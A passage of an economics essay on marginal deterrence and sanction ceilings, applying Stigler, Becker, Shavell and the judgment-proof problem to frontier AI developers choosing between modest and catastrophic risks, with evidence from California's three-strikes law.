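# Marginal deterrence when the heaviest possible penalty is smaller than the harm

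## What is marginal deterrence, and what ceilings does it run into?

A penalty schedule achieves marginal deterrence when it steers people who will offend anyway towards less harmful acts. George Stigler named this effect in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970) and gave two examples of penalties that lack it. If the law punishes both minor assault and murder with execution, a person set on assault has no legal reason to stop short of murder. If a thief will lose a hand for taking five dollars, he may as well take five thousand.

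Both of these laws are harsh, and they may well frighten many people out of assault and theft altogether. Stopping people from offending at all is called absolute deterrence. Harsh laws can produce a lot of it without any marginal deterrence, because marginal deterrence comes from the differences between penalties, and we can infer little about those differences from the severity of any one penalty.

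Companies can end up in the thief's position. A company can lose no more than it owns, so if a bad accident would already bankrupt it, a far worse one costs it nothing extra. The problem is worst where the range of possible harm is widest. A frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models) may have to choose between a project that risks a modest accident and one that risks a catastrophe for civilization. If the modest accident would exhaust the company's assets, it would face the same penalty for either outcome.

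The expected sanction is the probability of being punished multiplied by the size of the punishment. In Stigler's example, a $1,000 fine with a one-in-ten chance of conviction is an expected sanction of $100. The penalty gradient is how fast the expected sanction rises as the harm or danger of the act rises, and a flat gradient gives no marginal deterrence. The sanction ceiling is the largest punishment that anyone can impose on the offender, whether the limit comes from the offender's wealth, the offender's lifespan or a statute.

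Kalyagin (2026), in *The principle of marginal deterrence in the economic theory of crime and punishment*, finds that even theorists do not agree on what Stigler's phrase means, and adds that this makes marginal deterrence hard to test. The definition above follows Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, a survey of the economics of enforcement. Their examples are a polluter deciding whether to release a little or a lot of a pollutant into a river, and a kidnapper deciding whether also to kill the victim. An earlier paper, *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts*, makes the same distinction between a person considering a single harmful act and a person choosing one of several, such as car theft or burglary.

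Penalties also differ in what triggers them. A harm-based sanction is a penalty or damages award that courts impose only if harm occurs, like the damages a driver owes after a collision. A conduct offence, such as speeding, is complete when someone does the dangerous act, whether or not harm follows. The difference matters a good deal when the act may or may not cause harm. Suppose a risky project has a chance r of causing harm, the culprit then has a chance p of being punished, and the punishment is F. Under a harm-based rule, the expected sanction at the moment of decision is r × p × F. Under a conduct offence, r drops out because punishment doesn't depend on harm occurring.

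### An old argument about hanging thieves

The idea is much older than its name. In Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516), a traveller named Raphael Hythloday attacks the English practice of hanging thieves. He says that a robber who faces hanging either way has reason to kill a man he would otherwise only have robbed, especially since a dead man cannot report him. If killing the victim makes punishment less likely, then equal penalties give robbery with murder a lower expected sanction than robbery alone.

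Montesquieu wrote in 1748 that punishments should be proportioned to one another, since it matters more to prevent a great crime than a lesser one. Cesare Beccaria developed this into something close to a theory in *Of Crimes and Punishments*, published about sixteen years later. He compared the legislator to an architect counteracting gravity, with private interest as the constant force and punishments as the obstacles to it. He imagined a scale of crimes, from those that tend directly to dissolve society down to the smallest injustice to a private person, and a matching scale of punishments. If the law punishes two unequal crimes equally, he wrote, there is "nothing to deter men from committing the greater" whenever the greater brings more advantage.

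In Beccaria's account, the failure depends on the *advantage* the criminal gains from the greater crime, which Stigler put into his formula two centuries later. Beccaria also assumes, in matching a scale of punishments to a scale of crimes, that punishments can keep rising as long as crimes do. This is doubtful for the crimes at the very top of his list, the ones that dissolve society.

In *The Rationale of Punishment*, Jeremy Bentham agreed that punishments should be proportionate to offences, but he called the maxim "more oracular than instructive" because nobody had explained what the proportion consisted in. He tried to supply the rules himself. His rule for marginal deterrence was that when a person is choosing between two offences, the punishment for the greater must be enough to make him prefer the lesser. Two of his other rules reappear in the modern economics of crime. The evil of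 the punishment must exceed the advantage of the offence, and a punishment should be more severe the less certain it is.

Polinsky and Shavell remark that after Bentham economists left law enforcement more or less alone until the late 1960s.

### Becker's case for rare and heavy fines

The economist who took the subject up again was Gary Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*. He assumed that a person commits an offence when its expected utility exceeds what the same time and effort would yield elsewhere. On this view criminals differ from other people in their costs and benefits and need not differ in their basic motives. The state then chooses two things: p, the probability of conviction, and f, the punishment on conviction. Becker asked which combination costs society least, and wrote the loss as

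L = D(O) + C(p, O) + bpfO

Here O is the number of offences, and D(O) is the damage they do, net of what the offenders gain. C(p, O) is the cost of catching and convicting people. The last term is the social cost of the punishments. The coefficient b is about zero for fines, because the money moves from the offender to everyone else. It exceeds one for prison, because the offender loses his liberty and the public also pays for guards and buildings.

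Now suppose that offenders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the product pf. A one-in-ten chance of a $1,000 fine then deters them as much as a one-in-a-hundred chance of a $10,000 fine. Switching from the first to the second doesn't change O, the damage D(O) or the punishment cost bpfO, but it lowers C because the state needs fewer police and trials. The state should therefore keep lowering p towards zero and raising f to compensate. The argument is stronger if offenders dislike risk, because a rare, enormous fine then deters them more than a frequent, small one with the same average.

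Becker qualified this argument. The studies available to him suggested that offenders responded more to the probability of conviction, p, than to the severity of punishment, f. In his model, this means that offenders like risk, and the best p for risk-lovers is not close to zero. Judges and juries may also refuse to convict when the punishment is extreme, and society may object to treating the unlucky few who are caught so much worse than the many who are not. His model also includes a penalty gradient, because he thought that more damaging offences called for both a higher p and a higher f. He found that pattern across seven American felonies.

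The high-fine argument, though, treats each offence separately. For both littering and dumping toxic waste, it implies that the cheapest policy is the largest fine the offender can pay. Offenders with the same wealth would therefore face the same fine for either offence, so the fine would give someone who had already decided to break some environmental law no reason to choose the less harmful offence.

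### Stigler's objection

Stigler accepted most of Becker's framework and saw how strong the case for maximal punishment was. Execution costs less than long imprisonment, and seizing everything a person owns may cost little more than collecting a moderate fine. If heavier punishments always deter more and cost almost nothing, there is no reason to stop short of the maximum. Becker avoided this conclusion by counting the offender's gain as a benefit to society, which limits how much deterrence society should want. Stigler did not accept this limit, and asked what evidence there was that society places any positive value on the satisfaction someone gets from a murder or an arson.

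His own answer was that offenders choose at the margin, like everybody else. He made the point by taking Becker's formula for the expected utility of an offence that brings in an amount Y:

EU = pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

If the chance of being caught, p, and the fine, f, stay fixed, the derivative of expected utility with respect to Y is pU′(Y − f) + (1 − p)U′(Y). This is positive for every Y as long as people prefer more money to less, so the larger crime always gives the offender higher expected utility. Stigler noted that p and f have to rise with Y to prevent this. It also follows that a legislature cannot safely double every penalty in a well-made schedule, because doing so changes the steps between offences.

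He then stated what a rational schedule must achieve. In words, expected penalties should increase with expected gains, so that there is no marginal net gain from larger offences. To put this in symbols, let a criminal commit S crimes a year, each worth Q to him if it succeeds, let q be the chance that a crime succeeds (Stigler's own letter is p, which clashes with Becker's), and let F be the punishment if it fails. Stigler's verbal rule then becomes, for every Q:

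d(qSQ)/dQ ≤ d[(1 − q)SF]/dQ

The left side is the rate at which the criminal's expected takings grow as he moves to larger crimes, and the right side is the rate at which his expected punishment grows. If a burglar succeeds nine times in ten whatever the size of the job, an extra $1,000 in the haul adds $900 to his expected takings. His expected punishment must rise by at least as much, and since he is punished only one time in ten, the punishment itself must rise by at least $9,000. If larger jobs also fail more often, because victims guard large sums better and police pursue large thefts harder, the punishment can rise more slowly. Stigler expected victims and police to behave this way, and cited both as reasons why public punishments for theft do not grow in proportion to the sum stolen.

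He found little sign of the rule in the economic regulation of his day. A trucking firm that gave illegal rebates on freight charges faced a fine of $200 to $500 for a first offence, while a barge operator who wilfully did much the same thing faced $5,000.

In this condition, Q is the value of the crime to the criminal, not the victim's loss. Stigler used a separate symbol, Q′, for the value of the offence to society, and only in his rule for how much to spend on enforcement. The criminal's gain equals the victim's loss when cash is stolen, which may be why the distinction gets little attention, but the two can differ greatly for a risky technology. Suppose a developer could earn an extra $5 billion by choosing a more dangerous project, and the choice adds $1 trillion to everyone else's expected loss. Stigler's condition requires the expected sanction to be $5 billion higher for the more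 dangerous project, not $1 trillion higher.

Polinsky and Shavell use a more demanding standard, in which the expected sanction equals the harm at every level. Marginal deterrence then follows automatically. In their example, a polluter whose waste does $100 of harm a gallon faces an expected fine of $100 for one gallon and $500 for five, so it has the right incentive at each step. To set such a fine, the state needs to know only how much harm the act does. A schedule built on Stigler's condition also requires an estimate of the offender's gain, and a company knows its expected profits much better than any regulator can.

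Of the two targets for a developer, the one in Stigler's condition is much easier to reach. But even that target requires the expected sanction to keep rising, and the sanction cannot rise past the ceiling. Above that point, one extra dollar of profit is enough to break the condition.

### A company can lose only what it has

The most familiar ceiling is a company's wealth. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose the value of their shares but do not owe the company's debts. A company is judgment-proof when its assets are less than the damages or fine it owes. Raising the penalty above those assets adds no deterrence. In Polinsky and Shavell's basic model, the best fine equals the harm if the offender can pay that much. If he cannot, the best fine is his entire wealth, and the law deters too little.

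In *No Soul to Damn*, a study of corporate punishment, the law professor John Coffee (1981) showed that this limit can bind early when detection is uncertain. A $5 million fine deters a small corporation no more than a $500,000 fine if it can pay neither. A court can imprison a person who cannot pay, but not a corporation, so a corporation's wealth looks like an absolute limit on any threat against it.

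Coffee's example is a corporation with $10 million that can make $1 million from a crime. If the chance of being caught is 8%, the fine that cancels the expected gain is $1 million divided by 0.08, or $12.5 million, which is more than the company has. At any chance of detection below 10%, no fine can deter it. Coffee called this the deterrence trap. A company is in the trap whenever its gain divided by its wealth is larger than the probability of punishment.

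Coffee thought the trap was common, partly because many corporate crimes are easy to conceal. The consumer of an unsafe product often never learns what harmed him. Safety and environmental offences involve judgments that employees can rationalise, and prosecutors often have to prove intent. The gains can also be large, since a $50,000 bribe may win a $50 million contract. With a gain of $10 million and a detection rate under 10%, the fine would have to exceed $100 million, which Coffee thought few corporations, if any, could pay. The largest companies today could pay it easily, but they also have opportunities for larger gains, and the trap depends on how large the required fine is relative to what the company can pay.

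The trap Coffee describes is a failure of absolute deterrence, because the company commits a crime that an adequate fine would have prevented. Marginal deterrence can fail sooner. If his corporation could be deterred from some crimes but not others, and the fine for a moderately harmful crime were already at the $10 million maximum, the fine for a worse crime could be no higher, however reliable the police were.

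In practice the ceiling may be lower than total wealth. Coffee expected judges to resist imposing severe corporate fines because the fines fall on shareholders who did nothing wrong, a side effect he called the overspill problem. He also doubted that a company could raise the ceiling by borrowing, since banks would be reluctant to lend a newly convicted corporation the money for its fine, particularly with civil suits likely to follow.

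### A person has one life to lose

Prison can punish individuals beyond the limit that their wealth sets on fines, and Polinsky and Shavell see a use for it inside companies as well. An employer can do little more than dock an employee's pay or dismiss him, so the threat of jail can deter misconduct that the company's own discipline would not.

But prison has a maximum too. In their model the longest sentence is life, and for simplicity they assume that it is the same length for everyone. In practice, its length depends on how long the person lives. For an executive of sixty, a life sentence may mean twenty-five years, in which case a sentence of thirty years or more would keep them in prison no longer than a life sentence would. If the law already imprisons someone for life when recklessness kills a hundred people, it cannot impose a longer sentence when recklessness kills a million.

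Each added year of prison starts to add less to the penalty well before that point. Becker measured the weight of a prison term to the offender as the discounted sum of lost earnings and lost freedom, so distant years count less in the decision than near ones. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a twenty-year sentence weighs about as much as 12.5 years without discounting, and a forty-year sentence about as much as 17. Doubling the sentence therefore makes it only 38% heavier. The increase is smaller still for someone who thinks little about the future.

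Execution, the penalty in Stigler's first example, raises the ceiling a little and then fixes it. Nobody can execute an offender twice.

### A punishment cannot be more than certain

The expected sanction is the penalty multiplied by the probability of punishment, so a state that already imposes the maximum penalty can still raise the probability. For kidnapping, Polinsky and Shavell recommend devoting more police to catching kidnappers who kill than to catching those who do not, so that killers face a higher expected sanction even if the sentence is the same. But the probability cannot exceed 100%. If a company with $10 million faces an 8% chance of losing all of it for the lesser act, its expected sanction is $800,000. Making punishment certain for the worse act raises that to $10 million, the highest possible expected sanction for the company.

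Often the state cannot vary the probability in this way. A police officer watching a road sees litterers, speeders and people who run red lights, and the same level of patrolling determines the chance of catching each. Enormous harms are easy to notice, but it can still be hard to prove who caused them. Coffee observed that a polluted river gives little evidence of which company polluted it.

Offenders also have a reason to prefer one huge offence to many small ones, because each offence is another chance to be caught. If each offence carries a 10% chance of detection, a person who commits ten has a 65% chance of being detected at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Stigler concluded that criminals have a strong incentive to make very few attempts at very large sums. Similarly, a company that takes a single civilization-scale gamble risks detection only once.

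For the most extreme harms, the probability of punishment stops rising and collapses. A harm-based sanction needs a claimant or prosecutor, a working court, and a surviving defendant. A catastrophe that destroyed all of these would carry an expected sanction of zero, which is less than that for a minor accident. As with More's robber, the worst outcome removes the witnesses, but here it also removes the judge. A conduct offence avoids this problem because a court can try it while courts still exist, although the limits of wealth and lifespan still apply to its penalty.

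The people running the company would die too, and self-preservation surely restrains them to some degree, but this doesn't remove the need for a penalty. An executive who weighs only his own death counts one life out of some eight billion. If he would accept a small chance of dying for a large enough reward, the law does nothing to make him consider the other deaths.

### How far harm can outrun the ceiling

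A developer's market valuation overstates what it could pay after an accident bad enough to bankrupt it. Investors might value a hypothetical developer at $1 trillion, but very little of that would be cash. The valuation is a price for future profits, most of which the accident would destroy as customers and staff left. Data-centre equipment would have to be sold quickly at a discount, some of it would belong to lessors, and secured lenders would collect before anyone else. As a rough assumption, which may be too high or too low, $300 billion would remain for victims and the state.

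The harms also have to be expressed in dollars. Regulators who weigh the cost of safety rules use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people pay to reduce small risks. If each of 100,000 people would pay $100 to remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, the group pays $10 million to prevent one expected death. American agencies use values of roughly this size. Multiplying $10 million by eight billion people gives $80 quadrillion for human extinction. The method wasn't meant for such a case, and the result leaves out everyone who would have lived later, so it gives only an order of magnitude.

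| Loss | Most the company can pay | Share of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1 billion | 100% |
| $10 trillion | $300 billion | 3% |
| Human extinction, about $80 quadrillion | $300 billion if a court survives, otherwise nothing | less than 0.001% |

From the first row to the second, the loss grows 10,000-fold and the payment grows 300-fold. The payment stops rising once the loss reaches $300 billion, so it stays the same from the second row to the third, while the loss grows another 8,000-fold.

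These figures assume that punishment is certain. If it is not, penalties stop rising with harm at a smaller loss. Polinsky and Shavell's rule is to set an uncertain fine at the harm divided by the probability of detection, as long as the offender can pay it. The expected fine can therefore match the harm only up to the company's wealth multiplied by that probability. If the hypothetical developer has a 50% chance of being held liable, it reaches this ceiling at a loss of $150 billion.

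The conclusion does not depend heavily on these assumptions. Even if the whole trillion dollars were recoverable, it would cover only a tenth of the $10 trillion loss and one part in 80,000 of the extinction loss. A value of $10 million per person may be too high for a world in which most people are poor, but at $1 million the extinction loss is still $8 quadrillion. That is many decades of the world's present economic output, and no company could own assets on that scale.

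## What does a developer facing a capped penalty choose?

Suppose the law makes a developer pay for all the harm it causes, up to a ceiling C. The penalty for harm h is then the smaller of h and C, or min(h, C). If C is $500 billion, the penalty equals the harm up to $500 billion and stays at $500 billion for any greater harm.

If a project has a chance r of causing harm h, and a court is certain to find the developer liable, the expected penalty is

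r × min(h, C)

The ceiling may not matter for moderate accidents. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks whether AI developers could pay a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Trout, who works for a firm that underwrites AI insurance, finds that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay it, while start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. It was harder to tell from 2025 figures whether OpenAI and Anthropic could, and both have grown enormously since. Trout concludes that the major developers are mostly not judgment-proof. That seems right for a $20 billion accident, but the analysis does not cover a $10 trillion accident, which would be five hundred times larger.

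### Two plans with equal profits

The developer now chooses between two plans that would earn it the same profit. The maximum penalty is still $500 billion, well above the $300 billion that seemed realistic for a trillion-dollar company.

| | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of harm | 10% | 0.1% |
| Harm if it happens | $10 billion | $10 trillion |
| Expected harm | $1 billion | $10 billion |
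| Penalty if it happens | $10 billion | $500 billion |
| Expected penalty | $1 billion | $0.5 billion |

Plan B does ten times as much harm on average as Plan A but costs the developer half as much, so the developer chooses B. This saves it $0.5 billion and adds $9 billion to the expected harm. Without the ceiling, the expected penalty for B would be $10 billion and the developer would choose A.

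The developer prefers B because B's harm is less likely to occur. Under a flat penalty, it would be indifferent between the two plans only if they were equally likely to go wrong. Suppose the expected harm stays at $1 billion while the possible accident becomes rarer and larger. A 10% chance of $10 billion in harm carries an expected penalty of $1 billion. The expected penalty falls to $500 million for a 0.1% chance of $1 trillion in harm, and to $50 million for a 0.01% chance of $10 trillion. So a developer that can't reduce its total risk can still reduce its expected penalty by shifting the risk to rarer and larger accidents.

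Raising the ceiling can lead the developer to choose A, but only if the new ceiling is very high. If A and B are equally profitable, the ceiling must exceed $1 trillion. If B earns $5 billion more than A, the ceiling must exceed $6 trillion, even though A is still better for society because B adds $9 billion of expected harm.

This analysis assumes the developer is risk-neutral, as economists usually do for firms. A risk-averse developer would weigh plan B's possible loss more heavily, because B could bankrupt it and A couldn't. If it had $500 billion and its utility were the square root of its wealth, it would value the two plans almost equally, and a more risk-averse developer would choose A. The ranking in the table therefore depends on the developer's attitude to risk, but the flatness doesn't, because an accident causing $1 trillion of harm and one causing $10 trillion would both leave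 the developer with nothing.

### Preventing an accident and limiting the damage

A developer that has chosen plan B can still make it safer. It could test the system more thoroughly to make an accident less likely, or it could restrict what the system can reach and keep a reliable way to shut it down to limit the damage from one. Many real measures do some of both, but a capped penalty gives the developer very different incentives to pursue each effect.

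Suppose a containment measure would cut the harm from a possible accident from $10 trillion to $1 trillion. If the chance of an accident is 0.1%, the measure is worth $9 billion to society but nothing to the developer, which would pay $500 billion for an accident of either size.

Halving the probability from 0.1% to 0.05% is worth $5 billion to society, but it saves the developer only $0.25 billion, by cutting the expected penalty from $0.5 billion to $0.25 billion. The developer still has some incentive to reduce the risk, but it is one-twentieth as strong as it should be. That fraction is C/h, the ceiling divided by the harm, so it shrinks as the possible harm grows. For human extinction, using the rough figure of $80 quadrillion, it would be 1/160,000.

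The standard analysis of this weakened incentive is by Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. An injurer chooses how much to spend on care, x, and more care lowers the probability of an accident, r(x), with diminishing returns. The size of the harm, h, is fixed. Society wants the injurer to minimise the cost of care plus the expected harm:

x + r(x)h

An injurer who must pay for any harm he causes, but has only C to pay with, minimises something else (in the simplest case, where he is risk-neutral):

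x + r(x)C

Care is at its efficient level when one more dollar of it prevents one dollar of expected harm, or −r′(x)h = 1. The injurer stops where −r′(x)C = 1, so he spends too little on care because the penalty C is smaller than the harm h.

In plan B, suppose each halving of the probability costs $100 million. The first saves the developer $250 million and the second $125 million, but the third would save only $62.5 million, so the developer stops after two. Society would want six, so the developer leaves the chance of catastrophe sixteen times higher than it should be. If each halving cost $1 billion, society would want three and the developer would pay for none. Shavell proves more generally that an injurer with few enough assets takes no care, and that beyond that point care rises with assets.

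The same ceiling distorts the decision to start the activity. In Shavell's example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, because the most the utility can lose is $100 million. If our developer's only alternative to plan B were to do nothing, it would go ahead for any profit above $0.5 billion. Society should require a profit of at least $10 billion, unless the developer first made the plan safer. The injurer may not buy insurance that would correct the problem, since part of the premium would cover losses that he would never have had to pay.

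### When the injurer also controls the severity

Treating the size of the harm as fixed suits a plane crash, where the pilot's care affects the chance of a crash much more than its severity, but not plan B, where severity matters most. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest (2003), in *Judgment Proofness Under Four Different Precaution Technologies*, extended the model to precautions that reduce only severity, single precautions that reduce both probability and severity, and pairs of precautions, one for each. Their example of a pair is a ship's navigation equipment, which makes a wreck less likely, and its lifeboats, which save lives if the ship wrecks.

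With severity alone, they found that the injurer does either exactly the right amount or nothing. An injurer who expects to be insolvent after an accident loses everything however bad it is, so any money he spends on limiting the damage is wasted from his point of view. An injurer who expects to stay solvent pays for every dollar of harm, and has the right incentive. He therefore compares the two positions as wholes. If x is the cost of the best precaution and h* is the harm that would remain after it, staying solvent costs x + rh* and accepting insolvency costs rC. He takes the precaution only if

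C ≥ h* + x/r

Suppose that $1 billion of containment would cut the possible harm in plan B to $100 billion, which the developer could pay. This would reduce the expected harm to society by $9.9 billion. But with r at 0.1%, by the formula, the developer would buy the containment only if its ceiling were at least $1.1 trillion ($100 billion plus $1 trillion). Its ceiling is $500 billion, so it spends nothing. It would pay up to $0.4 billion for the measure, and only because the measure takes the harm below the ceiling. It would pay nothing for a measure that left $600 billion of harm, since that is still above the ceiling.

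When one precaution reduces both probability and severity, as driving more slowly does, the injurer takes either the right amount or too little. On the ship, the precautions are separate. An owner who goes without lifeboats saves their cost but would then lose his whole fortune in a wreck, so he may spend more than the efficient amount on navigation. Dari Mattiacci and de Geest show that this happens only if the ceiling is higher than the harm that would remain after the best severity precautions. Otherwise he spends too little on both.

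The containment example meets that condition. Once the developer skips containment, an accident would cost it $500 billion, five times the $100 billion of harm an accident would do with containment. The developer therefore values prevention five times as highly as society would if containment were in place. Its prevention is "too much" only relative to that safer world. Without containment, an accident would do $10 trillion of harm, so prevention is worth twenty times as much to society as to the developer.

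*When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* (de Geest and Dari-Mattiacci, 2004), a companion paper by the same two economists, examines another way insolvency can produce too much care. If precautions and damages are paid from the same assets, money that an insolvent injurer has spent on safety is money his victims can't collect. A dollar of precaution therefore costs him only 1 − r dollars, where r is the probability of an accident. With a 10% chance of an accident, that is 90 cents, a meaningful subsidy that can push spending on prevention above the efficient level. With a 0.1% chance it is 99.9 cents, so this kind of over-precaution is a minor worry for rare catastrophes. It never applies to measures that only reduce severity.

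Their numerical example also shows how abruptly the incentive to limit damage disappears. An injurer has assets of 100 and a 10% chance of an accident. If he relaxes a precaution so that the harm rises from 120 to 240, the expected harm doubles from 12 to 24, but his expected liability stays at 10 because he can pay at most 100. If the harm stays at 120 and he lets the probability rise to 20%, his expected liability doubles from 10 to 20. So when the harm is just above his assets, he has no incentive to make accidents smaller, though he keeps five-sixths of the incentive to prevent them.

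These results assume strict liability, under which the injurer pays whenever he causes harm. A negligence rule, under which he pays only if he took less care than the law requires, does better. Shavell showed this for measures that make harm less likely, and Dari Mattiacci and de Geest showed it for measures that make harm less severe. Suppose the law requires a measure that costs $0.4 billion and cuts plan B's possible harm from $10 trillion to $1 trillion. Under strict liability, the developer would refuse to buy it. Under negligence, buying it removes an expected penalty of $0.5 billion, so the developer complies. If the measure cost $1 billion, the developer would not comply, although the measure would still reduce expected harm by $9 billion. A drawback, Shavell points out, is that careful injurers pay nothing for the harm that remains, so they engage in dangerous activities too often.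 A negligence rule might get the developer to run plan B more carefully, but a careful developer would no longer owe anything for choosing B over A.

### An executive facing prison

Shavell lists prison among the remedies for judgment-proof injurers. It adds to the penalty, but it doesn't necessarily favour the safer plan.

Suppose a sixty-year-old executive can expect to live another twenty-five years, conviction is certain, and the sentence is five years for a $10 billion accident and life for a $10 trillion accident. Plan A then carries an expected sentence of six months (10% of five years), and Plan B about nine days (0.1% of twenty-five years). To make B as unattractive as A, the executive would have to serve 500 years for the larger accident.

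In Polinsky and Shavell's model, a person commits an offence if the gain exceeds the disutility of the prison term. If this executive would give up $10 million to avoid a year in prison, the threat of prison is equivalent to losing $5 million under plan A and $250,000 under plan B. The company already preferred B, and the threat of prison gives the executive running it a reason to prefer B too.

A capped penalty also gives an executive little reason to take precautions. If both $1 trillion and $10 trillion of harm lead to a life sentence, reducing the harm from $10 trillion to $1 trillion doesn't shorten the executive's expected time in prison. Halving the probability of the harm shortens it by only four or five days.

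### A developer who would die too

For some catastrophes, the prospect of dying would frighten a developer more than any law could. But most disasters that exceed a company's assets would leave its executives alive. At $10 million per life, plan B's $10 trillion corresponds to a million deaths. If those deaths fell at random across the world's population, an executive's chance of dying would be about one in 8,000 once the accident had happened, and about one in eight million at the time of choosing the plan.

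The objection is much stronger when the accident would kill everyone, but how strong depends on how likely the developer thinks that is. Few people would accept a one-in-five chance of death for any bonus. But a 0.1% chance is roughly a sixty-year-old man's risk of dying in an ordinary month, and people take risks of that size for money, for adventure, or because they believe in their work. An executive who expected the technology to cure the diseases of old age might even think it improved his own chances of survival. Yet if extinction is valued as an $80 quadrillion loss, the same 0.1% chance costs the world $80 trillion on average.

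The people in charge may also underestimate the probability. Trout reviews the psychology of rare disasters and finds that people tend either to round very small probabilities down to zero or to overweight them greatly, and that overconfidence is common in young industries full of venture-backed start-ups. Most of the research concerns consumers, though studies of managers find similar biases. An executive who rounds the risk down to zero won't fear dying from it or facing a harm-based sanction, since both depend on the same probability. If he thinks the chance of an accident in plan B is 0.001%, the expected penalty falls from $0.5 billion to $5 million. A conduct offence avoids this problem because its penalty doesn't depend on an accident happening.

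Competition weakens self-preservation as a motive for restraint, even in someone who judges the risk correctly. Suppose a developer is convinced that a rival will run the dangerous project if it doesn't. Giving up the project would then cost the developer's executives the profits without making them any less likely to die. A fine for running the project would still give the developer a reason to give it up, because only the company that ran it would pay.

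In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Believing that the technology could kill them was not enough to make them stop, and their companies went on to build far more capable systems. They may have thought the risk was small, or that the world was safer with them in the race.

### Lost profits and reputation

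When a company goes bankrupt, its owners lose its future profits as well as its assets. Trout describes a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which this loss gives owners a motive to keep the company in business. If an accident is the main threat to the company's survival, that motive can lead it to take more care than is efficient, which offsets the effect of limited assets.

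Suppose the developer's owners expect future profits worth $1 trillion, on top of the $500 billion that the company could pay in damages. An accident under plan B would now cost them $1.5 trillion, which raises the expected cost from $0.5 billion to $1.5 billion. That is more than the $1 billion they expect to lose under plan A, so they would choose A if both plans were equally profitable, and the objection succeeds on these numbers.

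The owners' preference for A is fragile, though. A $10 billion accident would also drive away some customers, and plan A is a hundred times as likely to have an accident. If the smaller accident cost the company more than $5 billion in future business, the owners would prefer B again. They would also prefer B if it earned them an extra $0.6 billion, even though it would have to earn an extra $9 billion to be worth its added harm. And their loss is still capped at $1.5 trillion, so once the company is certain to fail, cutting the harm from $10 trillion to $2 trillion saves them nothing.

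Future profits can also push a company towards the riskier plan. In Evans and Gilpatric's model, a company that mainly fears going bust through poor earnings takes even less care than limited assets alone would predict, because safety spending makes that failure more likely. A developer that is losing a race is in a similar position. If its owners expect $1 trillion from surviving, and plan B raised the chance of survival by one percentage point, the increase would be worth $10 billion to them, far more than the $1.5 billion that the accident costs them on average. Much of the $10 billion would come at the expense of rivals, so society would gain a good deal less than the owners.

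A company's concern for its reputation protects its customers more than it protects strangers. Trout finds that market pressure partly substitutes for liability when a product injures its buyers, who can go elsewhere, but does so much less when the victims never dealt with the company. Most victims of a $10 trillion accident would be strangers to the developer. Trout also expects that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant, would damage the whole industry. Each developer would then bear only part of the loss of trust that its own accident caused, and could suffer the same loss from a rival's accident even if it had been careful.

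Even the part a company does bear may not fall on the people who make its decisions. Managers usually hold their posts for a few years and answer to investors every quarter. If plan B's 0.1% risk were spread evenly over twenty years, a manager who stayed for four would face a 0.02% chance of being in charge when the accident happened, and could collect a bonus every year.

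## Do real offenders respond when the penalty stops rising?

It is hard to test whether flat penalties push offenders towards larger harms, because legislatures rarely change the gaps between penalties without also changing how harsh the penalties are. A law that raises every sentence to the same maximum may stop some people from offending while giving the rest less reason to hold back. A study has to separate these two effects.

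### California's third strike

California's three-strikes law of 1994 could have had both effects. A strike is a conviction for a serious or violent felony. One strike doubled the sentence for any later felony, and two raised it to at least twenty-five years to life, even if the new felony was minor. Someone with two strikes therefore faced much the same sentence for burgling an empty house as for robbing its owner.

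Iyengar (2008), in *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep Than a Lamb*, studied people arrested in Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Diego between 1990 and 1999. She compared people who had committed the same crimes in a different order. As she read California's three-strikes law, any felony counted as a strike once a serious one had started the count, so a burglary followed by a theft made two strikes, but the reverse order made only one. She measured how much the behavior of such people differed before 1994 and attributed any later change in that difference to the new sentences.

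People facing a third strike became 14 percentage points less likely to reoffend within two years, a fall of 28%. Those who did reoffend became 9 or 10 percentage points more likely to choose a violent crime. The mix of their offences shifted from burglary and theft towards robbery and rape.

Even on these figures, violent crime fell overall. Iyengar estimated that the law prevented 74,000 violent crimes a year by keeping people out of crime, and that the shift towards violence added 21,000. Repeat offenders also became more likely to commit their crimes outside California, so some of the improvement came from crime moving to other states.

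The shift may not mean that anyone chose a worse crime. Suppose that 100 people would have reoffended, 30 of them violently, and the law deters 25 of the non-violent ones and nobody else. The violent share rises from 30% to 40%, though the remaining offenders do what they would have done anyway. Iyengar considers this possibility and attributes about three-quarters of the fall in crime to non-violent offenders. But she notes that rapes and assaults during burglaries and thefts became more common, which suggests that some people did switch.

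More seriously, the study's design seems to rest on a misreading of the law. David Roodman, in his review for Open Philanthropy, *The impacts of incarceration on crime*, says that the statute counts only serious or violent felonies as strikes, so a burglary and a theft make one strike in either order. If he is right, the two groups in Iyengar's comparison faced the same sentences, and the differences between them don't measure the law's effect. Her study is the most direct test of how offenders respond when the penalty stops rising, but I would put little weight on its estimates.

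Roodman also reanalysed a study by Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok. It compared people with two strikes to people who had twice been charged with strikeable felonies but had received only one strike. Two-strikers had about 15% fewer arrests a year. The difference was mostly in drug offences, with no clear change in violent or property crime. The estimates show no general shift towards violence, but they are too imprecise to rule out a moderate one. Murder arrests were several times higher among two-strikers, but Roodman thinks this is probably a fluke because murder is so rare.

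### Robbers who kill their victims

Thomas More argued that a robber has reason to kill his victim if robbery and murder carry the same punishment. This argument can also be tested on three-strikes laws, which twenty-four states enacted or strengthened between 1993 and 1995. The typical law required at least twenty-five years in prison for a third serious violent felony, and the average murder sentence in 1992 was 23.5 years. An offender with two strikes could therefore expect about the same sentence for a robbery as for a murder.

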